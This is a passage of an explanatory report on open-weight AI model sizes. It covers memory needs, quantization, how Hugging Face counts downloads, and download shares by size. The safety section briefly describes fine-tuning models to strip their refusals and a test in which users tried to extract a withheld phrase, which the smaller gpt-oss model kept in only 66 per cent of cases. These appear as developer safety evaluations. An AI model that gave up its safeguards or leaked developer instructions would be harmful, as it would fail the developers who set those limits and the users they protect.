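# Which Sizes of Open AI Model Are Most Downloaded, Modified and Run

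## Open model families and why their sizes matter

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download and run, whatever its licence. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Large language models, which generate text, have from a few hundred million to a few trillion. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight families. Anthropic's Claude is closed, which means that its weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls and customers send requests to it over the internet.

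In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Few developers release all three. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the full data recipe. However, people need only the weights to run or modify a model.

Most people download the weights from a model hub, a site that hosts model files. Hugging Face, the largest, held more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about the company's own figures.

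### One family, eight sizes

Most major developers now release a family of models in a range of sizes, as Hugging Face (2026) noted in a spring review of activity on its platform. Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025, is typical. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 30, 32 and 235 billion parameters (0.6B, 1.7B and so on). The 235B model is the flagship, the largest and most capable of the family, and is nearly 400 times the size of the smallest. Four of the eight are small models, meaning they have fewer than 10B parameters. Alibaba also publishes several versions of each size, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how people adopt open language models, counts 66 models in the full Qwen3 family.

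The flagship and the 30B model use a design called mixture-of-experts. Each of their layers contains 128 blocks of parameters, called "experts", and the model uses eight of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). So only 22B of the flagship's 235B parameters are active at a time, which makes it much faster than an ordinary model of its size. Such models have two parameter counts, total and active. Lambert and Brand sort models by the total, so DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671B total parameters and 37B active, falls in their top class of 250B and above.

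According to Hugging Face, models with a few hundred million parameters support search, tagging and document processing, while models in the single-digit billions are common for coding, reasoning and tasks that mix text with images. Many of the very smallest are embedding models, which turn text or images into numbers for search and sorting and don't generate text. Lambert and Brand leave embedding models out of their figures but other studies include them, so statistics on "small models" may not be comparable across studies.

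Alibaba has kept to the pattern since, with variations. Qwen's release notes show that the next generation, Qwen3.5, came out from largest to smallest in early 2026: a 397B flagship on 16 February, models of 27B to 122B eight days later, and four small ones of 0.8B to 9B on 2 March. Alibaba kept its most capable line, Max, closed from January 2025 until August 2026, when it decided to open Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes this change of strategy. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95B of them active (Quartz, 2026). Licences also differ by size. The 27B model of the same generation has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but businesses that pass a $50 million threshold must negotiate terms for Max or pay for it through Alibaba's cloud, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

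Within one generation, larger models tend to be more capable. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* model card, a developer's description of a model and its test results, reports that Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B parameters scored 49, 63 and 69 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. How much size matters depends on the task. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, of about 117B and 21B parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model does about as well as the larger on competition mathematics when both can use tools, scoring 98.7 per cent to the larger model's 97.9. On short factual questions without web access, the smaller model got 7 per cent right and the larger 17 per cent.

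Model size and ability are much less closely linked across generations. Qwen3.6-27B beat the previous generation's 397B flagship on every major coding benchmark that Alibaba Cloud reported, though by only one point on SWE-bench Verified (77.2 to 76.2). A small variant can therefore match the previous year's flagship, at least for some kinds of work.

### What people do to a model after its release

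A derivative is a model made from another, called the base model. One common method is fine-tuning, which continues the training of a released model on new data to teach it a style or a subject, or to stop it from refusing harmful requests. Another is to train an adapter, which serves the same purposes with less computation. The developer freezes the base model and trains only some small added matrices, as a tutorial for the fine-tuning library Tunix explains. The usual technique is LoRA, which produces a small file that is used with the original weights. A third method, merging, combines the weights of several models into one.

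Quantization changes how a model's parameters are stored without retraining it. Developers usually train a model with 16 bits for each parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 or 4 bits makes the file a half or a quarter as large but reduces accuracy somewhat. Many of the quantized models on Hugging Face are in GGUF, a file format that works with llama.cpp, a free program for running models on personal computers.

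### How size decides who can run a model

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in memory, preferably that of a graphics processor (GPU). CoreWeave, a company that rents out such processors, describes the memory for the weights as a direct function of two things, the number of parameters and the precision. The sum is easy:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

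| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 470 GB | 118 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 810 GB | 203 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,400B | 4,800 GB | 1,200 GB |

The formula closely matches the published size of OpenAI's larger model. Of the model's 116.8B parameters, 114.7B are in the expert blocks, which OpenAI stores at 4.25 bits per parameter, or 60.9 GB in all. The remaining 2.1B, at 16 bits each, add 4.2 GB, for a total of about 65 GB. OpenAI's published file is 60.8 GiB, which is also about 65 GB.

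Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 22B parameters for each token, but the next token may require different experts, so all 235B have to be in memory. The total count is therefore the right one for judging who can run a model.

The smallest models in the table run on almost any computer. Mozilla's *LLaMA 3.2 1B Instruct* (2024), a repackaged version of Meta's 1B model, runs on most computers with 4 GB of memory. An 8B model at 4 bits fits on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI designed its 20b model for systems with 16 GB and its 120b model for a single data-centre GPU with 80 GB, which is out of reach for most households. Novita AI's *How Much RAM Memory Does Llama 3.1 70B Use?* points out that Llama 3.1 405B at full precision does not fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which have about 640 GB between them. Nvidia fit it on two of its newer H200s by reducing it to 4 bits.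 Even at 4 bits, Qwen3.8-Max would fill nearly two of the eight-H100 servers.

These figures are minimums, because a model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is handling. Meta measured its 1B model on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone. At 16 bits, the 2,358 MB file took up 3,185 MB of memory while running, about a third more. One of the 4-bit versions needed 1,921 MB and produced 50 tokens a second, compared with 19 for the original, but scored two points lower on MMLU. On a phone, the savings in memory and time are worth the lower score, which helps explain why quantized copies are so common.

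Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, because the training software must track how each parameter should change. *Selecting a GPU for Fine-Tuning*, from University of Virginia Research Computing, gives a rule of thumb of four times the memory of the model itself. For an 8B model at 16 bits, that is 64 GB, close to the 60 GB in a Hugging Face guide that Collabnix reposted. With an adapter, the requirement drops to 16 GB, and with an adapter on a quantized base it drops to 6 GB, which a gaming PC can handle. By the four-times rule, full fine-tuning of the much larger Qwen3-235B would take almost 1,900 GB.

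*Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from making it accessible, because anyone may download a system that very few can operate. A company with enough GPUs can download a flagship model and rent it out by the token to people who lack the hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows the demand for this. Three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) observed that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model themselves. Someone with an old laptop can use a trillion-parameter model this way, but they cannot hold a copy, and the host can see their requests and cut them off.

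### The presumption that small models are low-risk

Developers and governments who worry about open release worry mostly about flagship models, because these are now close behind the closed frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on advanced open-weight AI, stresses another reason for concern, which is that nobody can recall a model after its release and users can fine-tune its safeguards away.

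Both of those last points apply to a 1B model as much as to a flagship, yet developers tend to presume that the small variants need little scrutiny of their own before release. Meta has stated this presumption more plainly than most. Its card for the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, calls them "smaller and less capable derivatives" of Llama 3.1. Meta had earlier run "uplift" tests on Llama 3.1 70B and 405B to find out whether they would make a malicious person meaningfully better at planning or carrying out a chemical or biological attack. It determined that this testing also covered the 1B and 3B. It took the same view of its cyberattack testing, which had studied the 405B both as a hacker's assistant and as an autonomous agent in ransomware operations.

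OpenAI divided the work in a similar way. To see how dangerous an attacker could make its open-weight models, it fine-tuned only the larger one, the 120b, to comply with dangerous requests and to do better at biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI ran its everyday safety tests on both models, and the smaller one, the 20b, did somewhat worse on many of them. When a developer told the model to withhold a phrase and a user tried to extract it, the 120b kept it secret in 91 per cent of cases and the 20b in 66 per cent.

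Some policy proposals also treat models differently depending on how capable they are. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", and welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones entirely. The criterion is capability rather than parameter count, so a strong 27B model might well need testing, though a 1B model almost certainly would not.

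There is a decent argument for testing only the flagship model in a family. The most serious harms, such as help with a biological weapon, require a very capable model, and capability rises with size within a family. If the flagship falls below the danger threshold, the smaller models should too, so testing each of them would waste effort. This seems mostly right about the worst that a single copy can do, but it doesn't cover harms that don't require great capability, or account for how many copies are in circulation. In its model card, Meta acknowledges that systems built on smaller models have "a different alignment profile" from larger ones, and leaves it to developers to make sure that theirs are safe.

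Not all developers work this way. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two models in 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company ran its internal tests on both, fine-tuned them to remove their refusals, and then tested them again for dangerous knowledge. The company also assessed whether the models' accessibility could make harmful capability meaningfully easier to use. It found no material added risk over existing open models. No common rule requires developers to do any of this. *Beyond the Binary* surveyed the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no shared standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

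Whether the presumption is safe depends partly on reach, meaning how many people or systems have and use a model. The remaining questions are which sizes account for most of the copying, modification and use of open-weight models, and whether the risk is concentrated in those sizes or in the flagship models, however few people run them.

Four measures help answer the first question. Hubs publish download counts, in which a download is one request recorded by the hub's counter, not necessarily one user or one use. Hubs also list derivatives, which lets researchers count the fine-tunes and adapters built on base models of each size. Tools for running models locally, and the repackaged GGUF files used with them, give some idea of which models people put on their own machines. Hosted services report token share, the fraction of their total text that a given model processes. These measures are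 likely to disagree because memory strictly limits the size of model a laptop can run, while a customer of a hosted service can use the largest model offered without downloading anything.

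## How a model hub counts a download

Hugging Face shows a download count on each model's page, and most claims about which sizes are popular start from these counts. The counter tallies requests, so one person can add thousands of downloads, and thousands of people can use a model that was downloaded only once. The resulting error in estimates of popularity probably differs between small and large models.

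### The counter's rules

Each model on the hub has a repository, a folder that holds its files. Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for a few "query files" that a program normally needs to load the model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the usual one is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure. Counting every file would exaggerate the popularity of large models, because the weights of a large model may fill dozens of files.

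When someone loads an 8B model with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, the library first sends a HEAD request to get details about config.json without fetching the file. If the computer has no current copy, the library sends a GET request for the file and then fetches the weights, about 16 GB. The server counts both HEAD and GET requests for config.json and ignores requests for the weights. Read literally, this rule would count a first load as two downloads.

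Because HEAD requests count, a model can gain downloads when nobody is downloading it. The programmer debanjum, who proposed a change to Hugging Face's download code, pointed out that loading a model already on disk was slow without an internet connection because the code kept waiting for a reply from the hub. Unless a setting for offline use turns this check off, restarting a program can apparently add to the count. A forum answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* says that repeat loads from a local copy aren't counted, but that seems to conflict with the HEAD rule.

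Developers of other libraries can set their own rule. For NeMo, the server counts files that end in .nemo. For Diffusers, a library for image generators, it counts model_index.json and any weights in the top folder, since many people download those by hand. Quantized GGUF files count separately because each works by itself. Downloading a whole repository with ten GGUF versions of a model therefore registers ten downloads, although Hugging Face notes that most people take only one. Large models in this format are often split into several parts, and by the same rule each part should count as a download.

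The rules can also undercount downloads. The person who started the forum thread had uploaded two embedding models, a 2B and a 7B, whose counts stayed at zero for months even though both had a config.json. Hugging Face's support staff helped trace the problem to a "colpali" tag on the models, and the counts appeared once the owner removed it.

### Monthly and all-time figures

The download count on a model's page covers the last 30 days, so it can fall. The hub also keeps an all-time total, which programs have to request separately, as a reply in *Model download statistics* explains.

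Several models' all-time download totals fell in June 2026, which shouldn't happen to a cumulative count. A developer who recorded the totals every day reported the drops in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Between 8 and 13 June, Qwen3.5-4B went from 19.7 million downloads to 18.0 million, a drop of 8.6 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4 per cent. Another forum member suggested possible causes, including the removal of bot traffic and a bug. Hugging Face replied that it was a known issue the team was working on, but gave no cause. The thread restates the counting rules given above, so they don't seem to have changed.

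Anyone who calculates daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next day's will get a negative number for the days when the total dropped. Lambert and Brand calculate monthly downloads in much the same way. Their main series ends in March 2026, before these drops, but the drops could affect later updates.

Neither figure counts people. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the guide to a paid dashboard, states that download figures "are not deduplicated by user". To count its models' separate users, a company must buy detailed logs, in which a scrambled code replaces each user's identity or internet address. For datasets, *Datasets Download Stats* states that Hugging Face's server merges all of a user's requests for the same dataset within five minutes into one download. The documentation for models contains no such rule.

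### Automated traffic

Many requests come from software with no person waiting for an answer. Programmers commonly run automatic tests whenever someone changes their code, and a test of software for language models needs a model to load. A tiny one suits this because it loads quickly and the quality of its answers doesn't matter. A clear example is Hugging Face's *tiny-random-OPTForCausalLM*, a model from the company's internal testing group. Its weights are random, so it can't write anything sensible. In September 2025 its page showed 316,506 downloads in the previous month and no likes.

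This kind of traffic can stop suddenly. Some tests for DeepSpeed, a library for training and running large models, were failing because the hub had begun to reject their requests as too frequent. In June 2026, DeepSpeed's *Avoid HF Hub access in CPU unit test setup*, a code change, stopped those tests from contacting the hub. If enough projects did the same, the download counts of the smallest models would fall with no change in who uses them. AI agents, a newer source of traffic, may raise the counts. Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) describes them as "becoming a major force on the Hub".

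Some traffic is probably fraudulent. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI tool and installed data-stealing software. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, and the article reports a suspicion that someone had inflated the download count to win people's trust.

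### A test pipeline and a company

An invented example shows how these habits bias the counts by size. A software project's tests load a 0.5B model 1,000 times a day, while a company downloads a 600B model once, stores it and offers it to 100,000 people. At 16 bits the small model takes up 1 GB and the large one 1,200 GB, so the company has good reason to keep its copy. It may also cut the connection to the hub. The help thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment* gives the setting that does this in vLLM, a program for serving language models.

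If each load makes one counted request, a year's figures look like this:

| | Tests with the 0.5B model | Company with the 600B model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw downloads | 365,000 | 1 |
| One download per user per day, tests run from one address | 365 | 1 |
| One download per user per day, tests run from a new address each time | 365,000 | 1 |
| People served | 0 | 100,000 |

Real cases are less extreme. For instance, the company might restart its servers every week and forget the offline setting. A developer could also download a 1B model once and build it into a phone app with a million users, which would bias the count in the other direction. Still, the example is plausible. Lambert and Brand observe that a 1.5B model routinely collects 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400B model. They attribute this to the small model's lower running cost, the ease of building it into automated pipelines,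 and how often tests load it. A low running cost brings in real users, so some of the gap reflects real use, but they don't estimate how much of it each cause explains.

### How Longpre and colleagues correct the counts

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to remove automated downloads from the count, in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, and four of the nine authors work at the company. Unlike Lambert and Brand, they cover models of every kind, including embedding models and image generators.

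*Economies of Open Intelligence* counts at most one download per user per model per day. This removes rapid repetition but keeps repeated use over many days, which a later version of the paper defends as often the strongest available sign that someone is still using a model. In the example, the rule cuts the test pipeline from 365,000 downloads a year to 365, provided that the hub recognises it as one user. The hub may not, because automated tests often run on rented virtual machines with changing addresses. Yacine Jernite, who co-wrote the paper, lists such machines among the things that distort the counts in his note *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*

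Longpre and colleagues also drop every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. This removes more than a million of the hub's 1.88 million models, but only 2.4 per cent of downloads. It hardly affects each size's share of downloads, though it would greatly change a count of the models of each size.

The main analysis also excludes downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, because even with the daily limit applied, models from before 2023 had a suspiciously large share of downloads. The researchers blame this on outdated software that keeps loading old models. For example, vLLM's tests automatically download OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters that hardly anyone uses.

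This filter removes OPT-125M, but it also discards real use of older models. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, so the filter excludes all its downloads after July 2025, even though it is one of the most downloaded language models of all time. The filter also can't remove tests that use new models. Lambert and Brand warn that automated tests may use a small model with a new architecture to represent all the others of its type, which would inflate its count from the week of its release.

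The later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* checks how much the one-year limit matters. With no limit, old text and image embedding models take up a visibly larger share of recent downloads. A six-month limit preserves and sharpens the main trends in how concentrated downloads are among particular models, developers and countries. The test doesn't establish that the shares of different model sizes are equally stable.

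Longpre and colleagues count 2.2 billion downloads over five years after applying the daily limit and the 200-download cutoff. The public counter once showed 758 million downloads in one month for a single audio model, which led llama-anon to ask, in a post titled *Report*, whether the counter was broken. Raw and corrected counts shouldn't be compared with each other.

The researchers hired people to label a smaller sample of models for details that the hub doesn't record, such as training methods. The sample includes the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, for a total of 2,875 different models and 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring 2026 review attributes that 49.6 per cent to just 200 models, which looks like a misreading and makes downloads seem far more concentrated than they are.

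### How Lambert and Brand correct theirs

Lambert and Brand ask the narrower question of who leads in open language models. They track about 1,500 prominent models released since ChatGPT. Hugging Face gave them monthly download histories for six leading developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and since then their program has recorded the public totals every day.

They removed outliers from the history using a threshold of 2.5 times the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data. If a model gets between 10,000 and 14,000 downloads on the middle half of its days, the range is 4,000, and by the usual convention any day above 14,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 24,000 is an outlier. This method catches sudden spikes like that of the fake OpenAI repository, but not the steady traffic from a pipeline that makes 1,000 requests every day. The two studies therefore correct for different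 problems, and steady traffic is probably the more serious one for a comparison of sizes.

They also apply the filter only to the historical data, and from August 2025 they add each month's unfiltered downloads to the filtered total. Their headline figure is a sixfold rise, from 339 million downloads in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. The method changed during that period, so some of the rise may come from spikes that the filter would have removed.

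Since small models collect so many more downloads, Lambert and Brand also propose a measure that compares each model only with others of similar size. They call it the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = the model's downloads a given number of days after release ÷ the tenth-highest downloads in its size class at the same age

Thirty days after release, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads and the tenth-highest figure in its class was 500,000, which gives a score of 4.8. GLM-5, a model in the class of 250B and above, scored 20.2 at the same age. GLM-5 was more successful for its size, but this doesn't mean that more people downloaded it. The metric helps identify successful releases but not which sizes people use most, because dividing by the class's own downloads removes the differences between classes.

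### Filling in missing sizes

To compile statistics by size, researchers also need each model's parameter count, which most repositories don't state in a form that a program can read. Longpre and colleagues found counts for only 23.6 per cent of models, using a field that the hub provides for weights in safetensors, a common file format. They estimated most of the others from file size, which raised coverage to 98 per cent.

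The method is a regression that fits a line to models whose file size and parameter count are both known, then uses the line to predict the missing parameter counts. The algorithm, RANSAC, fits many lines to random subsets of the data and keeps the one that agrees with the most models, so that a few odd files don't distort the result. In a validation test the estimates had an R² of 0.86, meaning that they accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in the true sizes. That should be enough to tell a 1B model from a 70B one, but the estimates are less dependable near a boundary, such as the 10B cutoff between small models and the rest.

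Quantization makes it harder to estimate a model's parameter count from its file size. An 8B model at 4 bits takes up 4 GB, the same as a 2B model at 16 bits, so a line fitted mainly to 16-bit models would give 2B for both. Quantized models made up 12.2 per cent of 2025 downloads in the hand-labelled sample, so this error could make downloaded models look somewhat smaller than they are. A repository that holds several quantized copies of one model might cause the opposite error if the estimate uses the combined size of its files.

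Another approach is to leave out models of unknown size, as the blog post *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* does. The remaining models account for 96.94 per cent of the top 50 publishers' downloads but only 77.76 per cent of all downloads on the hub. Lambert and Brand largely avoid the problem because they study prominent models, whose developers usually announce their size. They sort models into seven classes: under 1B, 1–5B, 7–9B, 10–50B, 50–100B, 100–250B, and 250B and above.

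### What no correction recovers

Even with filters to remove requests that shouldn't count, a hub's download count misses any use that never produced a request to that hub. People get models from other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China. Cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models for customers, and many firms store a model on an internal server from which every employee and product loads it. Lambert and Brand acknowledge all of these gaps. The later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that its history also leaves out any model whose owner had deleted it or made it private by the time the researchers collected their data.

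Hugging Face advises researchers that download counts are "less reliable for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons". It therefore makes sense to give some weight to a tenfold gap between small and large models, but very little to a narrow lead of 4B models over 8B ones.

Lambert and Brand are more confident, arguing that the main trends hold despite the gaps because other usage data show similar patterns. This is reasonable for their main comparison, between Chinese and American developers, since companies in both countries release models in many sizes. It is less convincing for a comparison between sizes, because organisations download models too large for a laptop once and then serve them to many people. In their own report, a 309B model from Xiaomi quickly became one of the most used open models on a hosted service without a comparable number of downloads.

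## Download shares by model size

Models under 1B parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date on Hugging Face, and models above 100B account for 1 per cent. Among language models alone, the 7–9B size class has the most downloads, and models under 1B have only about a tenth of downloads. Both results are probably right, because they cover different sets of models.

The first pair of figures comes from Hugging Face's summer 2026 report and covers models of known size. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) and 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news story, repeat these figures. The table lists them with the other main results.

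| Source | Models counted | Period | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Wire, on Hugging Face's summer report | All kinds, known size | All time | None reported | Under 1B: 83%; above 100B: 1% |
| Hugging Face's summer report | All kinds | 2026 | None reported | Above 70B: 3% |
| *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* | Top 50 publishers, known size | Published in 2025 | None reported | Under 1B: 92.48% |
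| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds, at least 200 downloads | 2025, to August | One download per user per model per day | Median 406M; mean 20.8B |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 prominent language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Spikes removed up to July 2025 | 7–9B: 33.8%; under 10B: about 75% |

The 1 per cent and 3 per cent figures don't show a trend, because they use different size cutoffs and cover different periods. Some of the difference arises because the 3 per cent figure also counts models between 70B and 100B.

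### What else people download from the hub

Most of the disagreement comes from models that don't generate text. The hub's most downloaded model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model that Hugging Face lists at 22.7 million parameters. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire. All the language models that Lambert and Brand track had a combined 2.04 billion downloads from November 2023 to March 2026.

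Removing all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would barely change the share of downloads that go to tiny models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* found that it had 9.1 per cent of downloads among the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. Taking out a model with 9 per cent of downloads would lower the tiny models' share from 83 per cent to (83 − 9) ÷ (100 − 9), or 81 per cent. Their share is so high because the hub is full of tools like all-MiniLM-L6-v2. In Longpre and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, models that generate text accounted for only 20 per cent of downloads in 2025, while models that embed or classify text had 23 per cent, image generators 23 and audio models 9.

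All-time download shares also mostly reflect software that people adopted years ago. Thirteen of the hub's 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. A company that built its search engine around a small embedding model in 2022 has little reason to replace it, and each restart may count as another download.

The 92.48 per cent in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* is higher than Hugging Face's 83 per cent partly because it leaves out smaller publishers. The models it covers make up 77.76 per cent of the hub's downloads, so models under 1B received at least 0.9248 × 77.76, or 72 per cent, of all downloads at the time. If all the downloads it leaves out were also of models under 1B, the share would be 94 per cent. Hugging Face's figure is near the middle of that range, and missing sizes seem unlikely to overturn the main result that most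 downloads on the hub are of models under 1B.

That result is weak evidence of which language models people use. Lambert and Brand exclude embedding models because classifiers and similar tools can dominate download counts while having little effect on technological progress. With embedding models excluded, the 7–9B class has 33.8 per cent of downloads, the 1–5B class has slightly less, and all models under 10B together have about 75 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for models under 1B.

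The language-only figures are better for questions about the risk of text generation because they exclude embedding models, which can't write a phishing email or explain a chemical synthesis. However, they also exclude image generators, which matter for some kinds of misuse.

Hugging Face (2026) cautions in its summer report, as The AI Wire notes, that activity on the hub doesn't measure API usage, private deployments or market share. The data therefore don't establish the company's claim, made when it announced the report, that "small models still dominate real-world usage".

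### Why the mean is fifty times the median

Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while the mean was 20.8 billion, or 51 times as large. The median is the middle download when all downloads are ordered by model size, so it doesn't depend on how large the largest models are. The mean is the total of all the sizes divided by the number of downloads, and one download of a 671B model adds more to that total than a thousand downloads of a 0.6B model.

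A small number of very large models is enough to produce such a gap. Suppose that of every 100 downloads, 97 are of a 0.4B model and three are of DeepSeek-R1, at 671B:

mean = (97 × 0.4B + 3 × 671B) ÷ 100 = 20.5B

The median is still 0.4B. Without the three downloads of DeepSeek-R1, the mean would be 0.4B too.

The real distribution is messier, but a small share of downloads also seems to account for much of the mean size. Mixture-of-experts models made up 1.6 per cent of 2025 downloads in the hand-labelled sample. If all of them were as large as DeepSeek-R1, they would contribute 0.016 × 671B, or 10.7B, which is about half of the 2025 mean. The timing also fits, since the mean was 0.8B in 2023 and 1.8B in 2024, then rose twelvefold in 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

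Longpre and colleagues conclude that a few "power users" have moved to very large models while most of the community remains limited by its computing power. Hugging Face draws a similar conclusion from the same numbers in its spring review. The claim about power users is reasonable, but the evidence that computing power limits everyone else is weaker, because most downloads in the sample are not of text generators. Someone who downloads a 100-million-parameter embedding model usually wants a fast tool for sorting documents, and might choose the same model even with many GPUs available.

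The median language model download is in the 7–9B class, roughly twenty times the median size for the whole hub. In the shares from Lambert and Brand, models up to 5B account for about 41 per cent of downloads and models up to 9B for about 75 per cent. The 7–9B class is also about the largest that runs comfortably on an ordinary laptop.

### Adding up the top tens

Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded models in each of their seven size classes, with totals as of 23 May 2026. Adding these up gives another estimate of the shares:

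| Size class | Most downloaded model | Top ten together | Share of the seven top tens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B (108M) | 299M | 12.7% |
| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8M) | 844M | 35.9% |
| 7–9B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4M) | 650M | 27.6% |
| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b (68.3M) | 276M | 11.7% |
| 50–100B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6M) | 87M | 3.7% |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b (37.8M) | 78M | 3.3% |
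| 250B and above | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8M) | 119M | 5.1% |

Models under 10B have 76 per cent of the total, and models above 100B have 8 per cent.

Totals that count only the ten most downloaded models in each size class tend to overstate the share of classes with few models. In a hypothetical case, 200 small models have 1 billion downloads, 600 million of them from the top ten, and 15 large models have 100 million, 95 million of them from the top ten. The large models have 100 ÷ 1,100, or 9 per cent, of all downloads, but 95 ÷ 695, or 14 per cent, of top-ten downloads. The second share is higher because the top tens leave out 400 million of the small models' downloads and only 5 million of the large models'.

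Developers release far more small models than large ones, so the real download share of models above 100B is probably below 8 per cent. Counting only the top tens seems to have little effect on the share below 10B, which is about 75 per cent in the full set of models and 76 per cent in the top tens. The gap is larger for the 7–9B class, which has 33.8 per cent of downloads in the full set and 27.6 per cent in the top tens. A likely reason is that many 7B and 8B models are fairly popular without reaching the top ten, although the two snapshots were also taken about two months apart.

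One successful release can greatly increase downloads in a size class that has few models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has almost half of the downloads among the top ten models in the 100–250B class, and more than six times as many as the second-place model.

### Sizes within one family

Comparing sizes within a family removes some of the other reasons why one model might be more popular than another. The developer is the same, and the models usually come out at about the same time with similar training. These are the downloads, in millions, of four families in the same lists:

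| Family | Downloads by size (millions) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B: 152.4; 70B: 21.6; 405B: 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.5B: 42.9; 1.5B: 175; 3B: 89.4; 7B: 133.8; 14B: 37.6; 32B: 22.2; 72B: 6.7 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 108; 1.7B: 39.4; 4B: 46.3; 8B: 63; 14B: 17.1; 32B: 34.1; 235B: 4.4 |
| gpt-oss | 20b: 68.3; 120b: 37.8 |

The flagship has the fewest downloads in every family, but the smallest model doesn't always have the most. Qwen2.5-7B has three times as many downloads as Qwen2.5-0.5B, and Qwen3-32B has twice as many as Qwen3-14B. Many people apparently want the largest model that fits their hardware, which would help to explain the popularity of 7B and 8B models.

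The Llama 3.1 row covers the "Instruct" versions, which Meta trained to follow instructions. Meta also publishes a plain version of each size, mainly as a starting point for further training. The plain 405B has 20.6 million downloads, five times as many as its Instruct version and nearly as many as the 70B-Instruct. This is odd, because the plain 70B doesn't make the top ten in its size class and so should have no more than 3.4 million. Perhaps some large organisation or automated system kept requesting the plain 405B, but Lambert and Brand don't explain the figure. The choice of version matters because the 8B-Instruct has seven times as many downloads as the plain 405B but 39 times as many as the 405B-Instruct.

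The smaller of OpenAI's two models is downloaded less than twice as often as the larger, the 120b, which has nearly six times as many parameters. The 120b needs only one data-centre GPU, so it is much easier to run than most models above 100B. The family also has no 1B or 8B model for people with the least hardware. Large models therefore don't necessarily have a tiny share of downloads, because their share depends partly on what other models the developer offers.

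### How much of the gap is repetition

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has 175 million downloads, seven times as many as DeepSeek-R1, but it probably did not have seven times as many users. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the Qwen model had 50.5 million downloads within 30 days of its release, while a typical leading model in its class had 0.57 million. It raised the average for the class's top ten to 5.51 million.

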